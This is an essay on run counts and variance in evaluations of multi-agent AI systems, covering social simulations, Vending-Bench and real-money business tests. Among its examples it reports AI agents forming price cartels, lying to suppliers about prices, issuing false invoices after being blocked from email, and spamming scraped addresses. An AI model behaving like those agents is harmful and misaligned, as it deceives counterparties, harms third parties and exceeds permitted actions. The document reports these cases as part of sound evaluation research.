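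Memory can preserve such accidents. In a separate run, Alisch and colleagues swapped the memories and conversation histories of two agents with different lasting partners, but kept each agent's persona. Over the next 24 hours, one agent's former partner sent it no messages and sent 30 to the agent that now had its memory. In a continuation without the swap, she sent her original partner 574. The relationship in this case followed the accumulated history rather than the persona, but a single swap can't show how often this happens.

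### How demanding the stability criterion is

To compare the society as a whole, Alisch and colleagues calculated 37 measures for each run, such as how tightly agents cluster and how often they return messages. They call a measure stable if its mean across the ten runs is more than 4.44 standard errors from zero. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by √10, so this is the same as requiring

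standard deviation < 0.71 × mean.

Thirty-two of the 37 measures met this criterion, but it is lenient. Alisch and colleagues also ran the society ten times with another model, Llama 4 Scout, and the number of lasting pairs ranged from 31 to 97, with a mean of 64. Ten numbers in that range can't have a standard deviation above 35, or 54% of the mean, so the count would pass even though one run had three times as many lasting pairs as another. The criterion also becomes easier to meet with more runs. With 100 runs, a threshold of 4.44 standard errors would allow a standard deviation of more than twice the mean.

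The criterion is too strict for measures close to zero. The five measures that failed it describe whether agents favour contacts from their own region or with similar attributes, and all five had means near zero. If agents show almost no regional preference in every run, the runs agree, but the standard deviation can still exceed the mean because the mean is so small.

The relative spread across runs also depends on whether a probability or its complement is reported. A silent pair stayed silent for another hour with a probability of 98.6%, and the standard deviation across runs was 0.4% of that mean, the lowest for any measure. For the same events, the probability that the pair resumed contact was 1.4%, with a standard deviation of 29% of the mean.

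The spreads are more informative than the number of measures that passed. Among the 31 stable measures that Alisch and colleagues plotted, the median standard deviation was 17% of the mean, and the largest was 46%.

| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of private-message contacts that go both ways | 0.82 | 0.03 | 4% |
| Modularity (how cleanly the network splits into groups) | 0.43 | 0.03 | 7% |
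| Hourly chance that a lasting pair stays in contact | 0.814 | 0.053 | 7% |
| Small-world coefficient (clustering relative to path length, compared with chance) | 2.8 | 0.5 | 18% |
| Hourly chance that a pair in early contact becomes a lasting pair | 0.042 | 0.009 | 21% |

One run gives a good estimate of the first three. For the last, it gives only a rough value, because two runs would typically differ by about a quarter of the mean.

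Zhang and colleagues ran ten simpler, classic agent-based models ten times each with their original rules, and compared each run with the average of that model's runs. The typical deviation was about 9%, roughly half the median deviation in the society of 50 agents, though the two studies measured different things. Runs agreed least in a model of opinions, where the outcome was the final number of separate opinion clusters. A small disturbance can add or remove a whole cluster, but it changes an average only slightly.

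Aggregate measures of the society combine many pairs, so much of the chance variation cancels, as it does in a large housing market. Flint et al. also found that outcomes of their coordination game became less uncertain as groups grew. But some of the variation remains. If the 1,225 pairs in the Llama runs had been independent, the number of lasting pairs would have had a standard deviation of about 8, and ten runs would typically have had a range of about 24. The actual range was 66, so something in each run affected many pairs at once, making them more or less likely to last.

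### Other personas and other models

The excess of recurring pairs over the stricter baseline appeared only with the original personas and model. Alisch and colleagues ran the society five times with each of three other sets of personas and found no excess. Five runs are too few to rule out an excess, since random sets of five from the original ten runs didn't reliably show it either. But with the new personas, the number of pairs that lasted in three or more runs was only 70% to 77% of what the baseline predicts, so a hidden excess is unlikely. They point out that most of these agents kept more partners, so sociability accounts for most of the overlap. That would explain why there was no excess, but not why the counts fell below the baseline.

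The ten runs with Llama 4 Scout are a better test. No pair lasted in four or more of them, compared with 1.9 such pairs expected under the baseline. If the excess were as large as the original one, about 3.7 such pairs would be expected, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%.

The networks themselves also changed:

| Personas and model | Runs | Lasting partners per agent | Share of lasting contact with the main partner |
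|---|---|---|---|
| Original personas, Qwen | 10 | 3.2 | 58% |
| Original personas, Llama 4 Scout | 10 | 2.6 | 61% |
| PersonaHub or Anthology personas, Qwen | 5 each | About 5 | 47–50% |
| Twin-2K-500 personas, Qwen | 5 | 13 | 25% |
| Original personas, GLM-4.5-Air | 1 | 23 | 13% |
| Original personas, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 39 | 5% |

Ten consistent runs with Qwen would therefore not have shown that agents with the same personas keep twelve times as many partners when Gemini runs them. One run was enough to reveal a difference that large. Asking whether particular pairs recur also makes little sense in such a dense network, because most possible pairs last anyway.

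Smaller effects need repeated runs to distinguish them from chance. In the first run with Llama 4 Scout, pairs whose first messages expressed similar and strong emotions were 1.39 times as likely as average to last, a stronger effect than in the original society. The average over all ten Llama runs was 1.04, so the other nine averaged about 1.00 and the apparent effect in the first was chance. GLM-4.5-Air's figure of 1.17 also comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence that the effect carries over to that model.

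Agreement between runs can depend on the prompt, as with the layouts in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Downes and colleagues rebuilt a game in which 24 agents earn points by choosing the same letter as a partner. When they prompted the model to answer as an outside observer, as in the original study, 7 of 20 runs settled on the letter M. When they addressed the model as a player, all 20 did.

### What one run would have got right and wrong

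Any one of the ten original runs would have shown broad early contact giving way to a few lasting pairs, groups roughly as distinct as those in the other runs, and a high rate of returned messages. But its list of lasting pairs would have been a poor guide to the other runs. Of the 81 lasting pairs in an average run, about 37 lasted in no other run, and only about 10 lasted in four or more of the ten runs. Even the most persistent pair lasted in only seven. Someone who read the messages from one run and attributed a lasting pair to compatible personalities would often have been wrong, because the pair had lasted by chance.

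Salganik and colleagues found a similar contrast in their song experiments. In every parallel world, the songs' success was more unequal than when people chose independently. One world would therefore have been enough to see the inequality, but not to tell whether a particular hit succeeded through quality or luck.

Ten runs also give little information about rare events. By the calculation in the first section, an event that happens in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of being absent from all ten. Even though all ten societies narrowed to a few lasting pairs, the 95% confidence interval allows for this not happening in up to 31% of runs.

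## Markets and businesses run by AI agents, and how many runs their evaluations report

Evaluations in which AI agents compete or run firms vary in how many runs they report per configuration. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated year of running a vending machine, averages five runs per model. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes one 72-hour run for each of seven models. Reviews suggest that single runs are common in some related fields, but none measures the share of multi-agent evaluations that rely on a single run.

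### A simulated year with a vending machine

In Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and tries to make as much money as it can in a simulated year. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages but yields one score, the bank balance at the end of the year. An early mistake can affect the rest of the run, unlike on a coding benchmark with separate tasks.

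In the benchmark's first version, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Some agents misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and others drifted into long digressions from which they rarely recovered. These failures didn't clearly coincide with the model's context window filling up, so Petersson concludes that memory limits probably weren't the cause. A single run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have hidden either its risk of collapse or the fact that it usually made money.

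The current leaderboard gives each model's average balance with a ± figure, such as $11,182 ± $2,094 for Claude Opus 5. The table doesn't label the ± figures, which could be standard deviations across runs or standard errors of the average. With five runs, a standard error of $2,094 would mean a standard deviation of $2,094 × √5, or about $4,700.

The next table estimates how often the lower-ranked of two neighbouring models on the leaderboard would come out ahead if each were run once, assuming roughly bell-shaped results.

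| Higher-ranked model | Lower-ranked model | Gap in averages | Order reversed, if ± is a standard deviation | Order reversed, if ± is a standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra ($15,515 ± 1,074) | Claude Opus 5 ($11,182 ± 2,094) | $4,333 | 3% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 ($10,937 ± 1,181) | $245 | 46% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol ($9,619 ± 1,338) | $1,317 | 23% | 37% |
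| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 ($9,047 ± 1,604) | $572 | 39% | 45% |

Astra's first place is well supported if the ± is a standard deviation, because its lead is then about four standard errors. If the ± is a standard error, the lead is only 1.8 standard errors. In either case, none of the eight neighbouring pairs from second to tenth place differs by as much as two standard errors, so the order within each pair is uncertain.

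Readers also can't work out the worst result from an average, but the ± figure limits how low it could be. The lowest of five results can be at most 1.79 standard deviations below their mean. If the ± is a standard deviation, the worst Opus 5 run ended with at least $7,400. If it is a standard error, the worst run could have ended with as little as $2,800. The leaderboard also offers a geometric mean, which bad runs pull down further than the arithmetic mean. If four runs end with $10,000 and one ends with $500, the arithmetic mean is $8,100 but the geometric mean is about $5,500. Listing the five balances would be simpler and more informative than either mean.

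Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six runs each for three newer models. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. Andon Labs calls this the first time a Grok model has beaten the newest Claude Opus. If these models vary about as much as the top ten on the leaderboard, Grok's lead of $1,302 over Opus is 1.7 or 0.8 standard errors, depending on how the ± is read, so it may well be due to chance. GPT-6 Sol's lead over Grok is three times as large and much harder to explain by chance.

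Even the number of runs is unclear for some of the older models. The leaderboard presents Opus 5's $11,182 as an average of five runs, and Epoch AI's description of the benchmark, *Vending-Bench 2*, also lists five runs per model. But a chart in the September post labels the same $11,182 with six runs. One extra run would barely change the uncertainty, but calculating a standard error requires the correct number.

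### Competition at one location

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents' vending machines at the same location. Each agent has its own money and score, but the agents can undercut one another, trade or agree on prices. One agent's price cut changes its rivals' sales, much as early sales in the Sydney housing model influence later bids. A game therefore counts as one run, however many agents take part.

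In the September round, the three new models played four games. GPT-6 Sol won three of them and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. Someone who saw only the game it lost would have named a different winner. The three wins are weak evidence that GPT-6 Sol is the strongest of the three, because if the models were equally good, one of them would still win at least three of the four games a third of the time. Its lead of more than $2,400 and its strong results when playing alone are better evidence.

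The same model came first in the Arena and in the solo runs, but the other two changed order, though Andon Labs describes the Arena as matching the solo results. Grok finished $1,302 ahead of Opus 5.5 in the solo runs and $164 behind it in the Arena. Competition may affect the two models differently, or they may be close enough that chance decides their order each time. Four games are too few to tell which explanation is right.

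The number of runs matters at least as much when the evaluations describe how the models behave. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 100% for the share of games in which it would do so. Its successor, Opus 5.5, did not take part in a cartel in any of its four games. If the two models had the same tendency, a split this clean would occur by chance once in 210 times.

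However, Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol and a Kimi model, while Opus 5.5 played against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. A cartel needs a willing partner, so part of the difference could come from the opponents. Opus 5.5's reasoning is some evidence against this explanation, since the model considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Running both models against the same opponents would test the explanation more directly.

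A total over several games is less informative than a count of the games in which something happened. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Those 11 could be about two per game, or nearly all from one game. Over six games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. Opus 5's total is too small for it to have been generous in any game, but most of GPT-5.6 Sol's could have come from a single game.

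TechRepublic also attributes Opus 5's average of $11,182 to competitive play, but that figure comes from the solo benchmark. The article therefore pairs a score from one setting with behaviour from another, and the two settings differ in the prices an agent can charge and the actions it can take.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a separate internal simulation. An evaluator who saw only one of those runs would have had a 25% chance of seeing no cartel and might have described the model as a fair competitor. Even with 12 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the cartel rate is wide, from 43% to 95%.

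Some of the most memorable details in these reports come from single runs. On day 200 of one solo run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the reduced amounts. In another run, it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number. By that standard, the two emails show that Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers in at least two runs, but they don't show how often it does so.

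Claims that a model never does something need more runs. According to the September post, GPT-6 Astra never lied. Six runs without a lie, the number of runs given in the post's chart, would still be compatible with lies in up to 46% of runs, by the same 95% method. Each run contains many opportunities to lie, so six clean runs are stronger evidence of honesty than six single observations would be. But if only a rare situation triggers deception, such as a supplier refusing a discount when money is short, a model could be honest in many ordinary negotiations and still lie in that one.

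### Fifteen real businesses

In December 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test in which three models each ran five online businesses with real money. It lists the sales and profit of each business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon chose their own business ideas and started each business with $1,000. Each business had a bank account, a payment service, web hosting and email, and its agent could create sub-agents. The rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. No human could help during the 77 hours.

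All 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Losses of the five businesses | Average loss | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $203 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256 | 1 |

The benchmark gives every result, so a reader can compare a single run with the whole set. Someone who saw only each model's best business would see losses of $18 for Astra, $95 for Fable and $130 for Gemini, and no sales by any of them. The models would rank in the same order as they do by average, but the losses would look small. The reader could reasonably conclude that all three models were cautious and that none could find customers.

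If each model had run only its worst business, the losses would have been $254 for Astra, $311 for Gemini and $503 for Fable. Fable would have dropped to last place after losing half its capital in three days. It would also have been the only model with any sales, because its worst business sold two funeral programmes. A reader might have concluded that Fable was the most reckless of the three and the only one able to attract buyers. Fable lost no more than $177 in any of its other four businesses.

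Choosing one business at random from each model gives a fairer idea of what one run per model would have shown. There are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible choices. Astra comes first in 104 of them (83%), but all three models appear in the published order in only 72 (58%). Fable does worse than Gemini in 28% of pairings and worse than Astra in 84%.

Five businesses per model still leave part of the ranking uncertain. Astra's average loss is about three standard errors smaller than Gemini's, so that difference is probably real. Astra's advantage over Fable is 1.3 standard errors, because the funeral business makes Fable's results so variable. Fable's advantage over Gemini is only 0.6 standard errors.

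The five businesses are also not quite repeats in the way that five runs of a simulation are. Andon Labs can restart its simulated vending machine from the same state as often as it likes, but it can't restart a real market. It makes sense for the business ideas to vary, because a model's choice of idea is part of what the test measures. But all 15 businesses started on 30 November, and some sold Christmas products, such as letters from Santa. Repeating the test in February might raise or lower every result together, and Andon Labs can't measure that effect from five businesses launched on the same day.

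The ranking's main weakness, which more runs wouldn't fix, is that ranking by profit mostly favors low spending when almost nobody buys anything. Astra came first without making a sale, partly because it spent only $65 per business on advertising. Apart from any fixed charges, an agent that did nothing would have lost nothing and beaten all 15. The results support the conclusion that none of these models could quickly build a profitable business under these rules, but they are weaker evidence about which model is best at business.

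### One run for each of seven models

Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models a computer and $300 and told it to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had earned any revenue. The report mainly describes what individual agents did. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for $12,431 of work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a technology forum and sent them spam. Muse paused for more than 40 hours straight. The researchers voided all the invoices and disabled the accounts.

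One run is enough to show that Qwen 3.8 can do this, which gives an operator good reason for concern when deciding whether to give it a payment account. But a single run doesn't show that Qwen is more likely to do it than any of the other six models tested. At 95% confidence, one run with false invoices is compatible with a rate as low as 2.5%, and one clean run with a rate as high as 97.5%.

Events during the run may also have shaped what Qwen did. It sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, then switched to sending false invoices through Stripe, a payment company. If the providers had acted more slowly, Qwen might have kept sending emails until the 72 hours ended. It could be that Qwen often sends false invoices after a block like this, but that such blocks are rare. Repeated runs would show how often the block occurs and what Qwen does after it.

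The finding that almost every agent spent most of its time inactive has better support, because it recurs across models. Running seven models once each is enough to detect a tendency that most of them share, but not to measure how much any one model varies between runs. The absence of revenue has similar support, and the 15 loss-making businesses in Andon Labs' test are consistent with it, though three of them made several sales.

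The agents used about $2,800 of computing, or $400 each on average, and spent another $360 on real transactions, so ten runs per model would cost around $32,000 in total. In the repeats, the agents would also send more spam and false invoices to people who never agreed to take part, which is a better reason than money for moving the repeats into a simulation.

### Reporting in related fields

The evidence on wider practice covers social simulations and benchmark papers, not AI-run businesses in particular. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact to simulate human behaviour. They write that "most rely on a single model run" and compare this to drawing conclusions from a single case study. They also found that none of the studies included the sensitivity analysis needed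 to judge reliability, which they attribute to the high cost of running language models.

Larooij and Törnberg don't give a count for "most" or list which studies used one run. They also excluded studies in which agents only complete tasks, so their finding doesn't extend to tests such as Vending-Bench.

The review's findings on validation make the reliance on single runs more worrying. Of the 35 studies, 22 relied mainly on subjective evidence that their simulations were realistic, such as a judge's opinion that the agents seemed believable or a loose resemblance to known social patterns. Fifteen studies had no other kind of validation. A judge may find every run of a simulation believable even if different runs end with different groups in the majority.

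The closest evidence for benchmark papers is an audit of disclosure, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026). It scores eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older benchmarks of separate questions. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had been unable to explain why two reports gave scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified. The reports used different scaffolds, and neither gave enough detail to tell whether the scores were comparable. The gap is wider than any that Bjarnason and colleagues saw between repeated runs of one coding agent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

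The audit has five categories: the benchmark version, the software around the model, the settings used to query it, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. Each paper receives 0, 0.5 or 1 in each category that applies. The agent papers averaged 0.38 overall and the older ones 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported what its runs cost.

These scores measure how fully a paper discloses its methods, so they are a poor guide to whether it repeated its runs. The number of attempts per task is one item in the query settings category, where the agent papers averaged 0.56 and the older papers 0.50. The overall gap therefore comes from other categories, none of which includes error bars. AgentBench, a set of tasks in eight environments, received full marks for its query settings although it reported only one evaluation per model. The original SWE-bench paper, which also made one attempt per task,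 received half marks because it left out other details.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe the audit as a pilot. One person scored each paper once, and some scores were close calls. They say the averages describe only these twelve papers, not the wider literature. The 0.38 figure is not the share of agent benchmarks that are reliable, and it can't be used to estimate how many are.

Some papers explain why they don't report error bars. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained single models on debates between groups of agents, so that one model could roughly match a group's reasoning with less computing. The checklist that NeurIPS asks researchers to complete with their papers includes a question about error bars. Luo and colleagues answered "No", explaining that repeated experiments would have required too much computing. They had already run 120 experiments with different combinations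 of models, training data and tests.

Covering many combinations can partly make up for not repeating any of them. One of the methods tested, which rewards correct steps of reasoning, improved the smallest student model's score on a set of school mathematics problems in all four results with the larger Qwen model as teacher. The score rose from 41.93% to between 42.46% and 42.84%, depending on the training data. If each result were equally likely to be a gain or a loss by chance, four gains would occur one time in 16. But all four results are compared with the same starting score. If that score were half a point too low, all four gains would shrink or disappear together. Repeating the baseline a few times would remove much of this doubt and take far less work than repeating all 120 experiments.

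Cost also limits how often long business simulations can be repeated. A single year of Vending-Bench 2 costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Six runs of Astra cost nearly $4,900 and were enough to place it well above most other models, but some comparisons would take far more runs. Even if the leaderboard's ± figures are standard deviations, the $245 gap between the scores of Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 would reach two standard errors only with about 385 runs of each. At the price of Opus 5.5, that would cost about $183,000 per model and show little more than that the two are nearly tied.

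## Designing an evaluation that measures the spread

An evaluator who can run an agent system 100 times has to choose how many configurations to test and how often to repeat each one. If every run tests a different configuration, the evaluation covers many of them but doesn't show how much the results of any one vary. Running a single configuration 100 times measures its spread well but gives no comparison with the alternatives. Most useful evaluations test several configurations and repeat each one, with the right balance depending on the question.

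### Variation within and between configurations

Let S be the score of a run and C its configuration. The total variance of the scores has two parts:

Var(S) = E[Var(S | C)] + Var(E[S | C]).

The total variance in scores has two parts. The first is the variance among runs of the same configuration, averaged over the configurations. The second is the variance of the configurations' true average scores. *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026) applies this split to model scores that change with the hardware and system settings.

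To estimate the first part, an evaluator runs each configuration R times, calculates the variance of its R scores, and averages these variances. The observed averages also differ partly by chance, so the estimate of the second part is

variance of the averages − (variance within configurations) / R.

With one run per configuration, an evaluator can't calculate how much scores vary between runs of the same configuration. The variance across all the scores combines that variation with differences between configurations. Scores of 40, 50, 60 and 70 could come from four configurations that differ in quality and score the same on every run, or from four equally good configurations whose runs have a standard deviation of about 13.

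An evaluator can separate the variance within configurations from the variance between them by making an extra assumption. They could assume that the variance within configurations is the same as in an earlier test of a similar system, or that certain design choices don't interact, so any leftover differences are due to chance. The split will be wrong if the assumption is wrong.

The same problem affects scoring. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, separates variation between scenarios, between repeated trials and between repeated judgments by a language model. Trials accounted for 40–80% of the variance on the metrics that the model judged. Separating the agent's variation from the judge's requires several judgments of the same trial, because repeating only the trials changes both the agent's run and the judgment each time.

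Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Business Arena*, had 15 models each run a simulated export shop ten times, with $80,000 to start. Runs of the same model accounted for 35.2% of the variation in final net worth. They also calculated the reliability of an average of k runs, known as the intraclass correlation:

between-model variance / (between-model variance + within-model variance / k).

The value was 0.626 for one run, 0.893 for five and 0.944 for ten. These values are high partly because the best model's average was nine times the worst's. The top two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, were $19,621 apart, which is less than one standard error, so ten runs each aren't enough to tell which is better.

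All 150 runs also used the same simulated market. Pan and colleagues point out that testing whether the ranking holds in other markets would take several market seeds. An evaluator must therefore decide what to vary between repeats. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists tool errors, network delays, retries and timeouts as sources of variation, in addition to the model's randomness. A test that replays saved tool responses leaves out most of these sources.

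### Testing two design choices together

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a team of agents benefits from a coordinator, from a shared memory, or from the two together. This takes four configurations. If y₁₀ is the average score with a coordinator and no shared memory, and the other subscripts follow the same pattern, the interaction is

(y₁₁ − y₁₀) − (y₀₁ − y₀₀).

The interaction is the effect of memory with a coordinator minus its effect without one. If each configuration has n runs with standard deviation σ, each average has variance σ²/n. The four variances add, so the interaction has a standard error of 2σ/√n. The table uses σ = 10 points.

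| Runs per configuration | Total runs | Standard error of the interaction | Standard error of one choice's average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 20 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 40 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 120 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

Suppose memory really adds 5 points without a coordinator and 20 points with one, an interaction of 15. With one run per configuration, the estimated interaction has a standard error of 20 and would have the wrong sign 23% of the time. With 30 runs each, the interaction is about four standard errors from zero. An evaluator with single runs also couldn't estimate the standard error, because it takes all four scores to estimate a baseline, two effects and an interaction, which leaves no data for measuring how much scores vary between runs.

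About 14 runs per configuration would give an 80% chance of detecting this interaction at the 5% significance level. Detecting an interaction half as large would take four times as many runs. If some configurations vary more than others, extra runs help most in those with the widest spread.

### How well a few runs measure the spread

When outcomes follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from n runs is typically off by about 1 / √(2(n − 1)) of its true value.

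| Runs | Typical error | 95% interval if the estimate is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 6.0 to 28.7 |
| 10 | 24% | 6.9 to 18.3 |
| 30 | 13% | 8.0 to 13.4 |
| 100 | 7% | 8.8 to 11.6 |

Comparing two spreads is even harder. With five runs of each configuration, one standard deviation must be about 3.1 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With 30 runs of each, a ratio of 1.45 is enough. An evaluator who wants to know, as the Sydney researchers did, whether a design choice widens the spread therefore needs many runs of each configuration.

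Estimating the average spread takes fewer runs per configuration, because the estimate can pool data from many configurations. Two runs of each of 50 configurations measure the average spread about as precisely as 51 runs of a single configuration measure that one's spread. But the pooled figure doesn't show whether any configuration has an unusually wide spread.

Evaluators often use a small pilot to decide how many runs the main test needs. That number is proportional to the variance, so a pilot that underestimates the standard deviation by 35% leads to a test with 42% of the necessary runs. Jarmak cites Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer's (2018) recommendation of at least 20 pilot runs and advises adding a margin.

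### Reporting outcomes that are skewed or fall into groups

The outcomes of long episodes often don't follow a bell curve, so an average and a standard deviation can describe them poorly. The next table shows results for four of the models in *Business Arena*. A run counts as having lost money if it ended with less than the initial $80,000.

| Model | Average final net worth | Standard deviation | Runs that lost money | 95% interval for the loss rate |
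|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $117,481 | $18,816 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Kimi K3 | $112,278 | $42,644 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Opus 4.8 | $93,946 | $36,729 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $89,423 | $50,974 | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |

Opus 4.8 and Qwen 3.8 Max made a profit on average but lost money in most runs, because a few good runs raised the average. Someone deciding whether to give either model $80,000 would want to know the loss rate as well as the average.

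The simplest way to show the spread is to plot every run as a point, which reveals skew, clusters and outliers without assuming a shape for the distribution. The median and other quantiles can then summarise the plot. With 30 runs, the 10th and 21st smallest values form a 95% confidence interval for the median, but 30 runs give little information about the worst 1% of outcomes.

The worst run is also worth reporting, along with the number of runs, because the lowest score tends to fall with more runs. On average, the worst of five runs is at about the 17th percentile of possible outcomes, and the worst of 30 is at about the 3rd. Comparing the worst of five runs of one system with the worst of 30 runs of another would therefore be unfair to the second.

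Evaluators should also define failure before they see the results, for example as losing half the starting money, and report the failure rate with an uncertainty interval. A definition chosen afterwards can make almost any system look safe or dangerous.

Outcomes can also fall into two groups. Suppose 80% of runs score near 90 and 20% score near 10, with a standard deviation of 5 inside each group. If p is the share in the first group, d the distance between the groups and w the standard deviation inside each, the total variance is

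p(1 − p)d² + w².

Here the variance is 1,024 between groups plus 25 within them, so 98% of it comes from which group a run lands in. The average is 74 and the standard deviation is 32, but hardly any run scores near 74. The share of runs in each group and each group's average describe the results much more clearly.

Wiedmann and colleagues similarly recorded whether each run of their scientific tasks finished, whether its score clearly beat a trivial answer, and how close that score came to the specialist model's. On the redshift task, 53.8% of the finished runs failed to beat the trivial answer. Across the tasks, giving the small and medium models more time raised the share of runs that finished but lowered the average score of those that did, so reporting only the scores would have hidden the higher completion rate.

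Magliocca and colleagues used an index called PAWN to compare whole distributions instead of variances. PAWN measures the distance between cumulative distributions and can focus on one part of them, such as rare but damaging outcomes.

Comparing an ensemble with reality raises another problem, because the real record is a single history. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* partly solves this by comparing its 30 simulated months of forum activity with 30 separate 30-day windows from the real forum Voat, which gives the real data a spread too. But the windows come from one community at different times, so their spread measures how much that community changed rather than how differently its history could have gone.

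### Rules for choosing the number of runs

Power analysis starts from the smallest difference in averages, δ, that would change a decision. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level requires about 16σ²/δ² runs per configuration, where σ is the standard deviation across runs. If σ is 10 points and δ is 5, each configuration needs about 64 runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends this method for AI agents.

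In *Controlling for false negatives in agent-based models*, Secchi and Seri (2016) argue for a stricter standard in simulations, where extra runs usually cost less than extra human subjects. They recommend a 95% chance of detection at the 1% significance level, which raises the required number of runs to about 36σ²/δ², or 144 in this example. Of the 69 agent-based modeling articles they reviewed, most had too few runs for their tests, while some had more than they needed.

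A sample large enough to compare averages can be far too small to compare rates of rare failures. If one system fails in 1% of runs and another in 3%, detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 765 runs of each system. Sixteen runs are enough to detect a 10-point difference in averages in the example above, but a failure that occurs in 3% of runs has a 61% chance of never appearing in sixteen.

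Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough?*, object to significance tests for simulations because any difference, however trivial, becomes significant with enough runs. Fixing δ in advance answers much of this objection, since it tells the modeller which differences are too small to matter. Their alternative is to stop when the variance settles:

1. Do at least 30 runs.
2. Divide the variance of the outcome by its mean and multiply by 100.
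3. Add one run and recalculate.
4. Stop when the result has changed by less than a chosen threshold, Ω, for a chosen number of runs in a row.
5. With several outcomes, continue until the slowest one settles.

This rule doesn't require guessing the size of an effect, but its threshold depends on the units. Because variance is in squared units, measuring money in thousands of dollars instead of dollars makes the figure in step 2 a thousand times smaller. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean would avoid this.

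A variance estimate can also settle on the wrong value. Suppose a business collapses to zero in 2% of runs and otherwise ends the year with about $10,000, with a standard deviation of $1,000. The standard deviation across all runs is about $1,700. If the modeller stops after 50 runs because the variance seems to have settled, there is a 36% chance that none of those runs collapsed. The estimate would then be about $1,000, and the modeller could not tell from the data that it was too low.

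*Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (2021) found that 100 runs of one economic model gave a test on bankruptcies little power, so a fixed number of runs that works for one outcome may not work for another. Some software instead adds runs until the confidence interval around an average is narrow enough. This rule can also fail when the event being measured is rare. If the first runs contain no failures, the usual interval for the failure rate has zero width, and the program stops immediately.

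Consistency analysis compares several groups of runs of the same configuration. It calculates the probability that a result from one group exceeds a result from another, and increases the group size until this probability stays close to one half. *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models* (2019) found 100 runs sufficient for a model of damaged cells. But if one group of 100 contains a single collapse and another contains none, the probability moves only from 0.5 to 0.505, no matter how severe the collapse is.

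A number of runs that is enough for most configurations can be too few for the most interesting ones. In *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025), the average variance settled at four runs for an output that records whether the simulation converged. But in a configuration where half the runs converge, four runs would still leave a standard error of 25 percentage points in the estimated convergence rate.

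Repeating runs doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated attempts at the same coding tasks. At a correlation of 0.95, even unlimited repeats would remove only 5% of the variance in the overall score, and at 0.59 they would remove 41%.

For rare failures, the missed-outlier calculation in the first section is a better starting point than any of these rules. To use it, the evaluator has to name the failure and decide how rare it must be before missing it is acceptable.

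### Getting more from a limited budget

Paired seeds reduce the number of runs needed to compare two configurations. The evaluator gives both the same chance events, such as the same suppliers and customers, and analyses the difference within each pair. If the paired scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ) / n.

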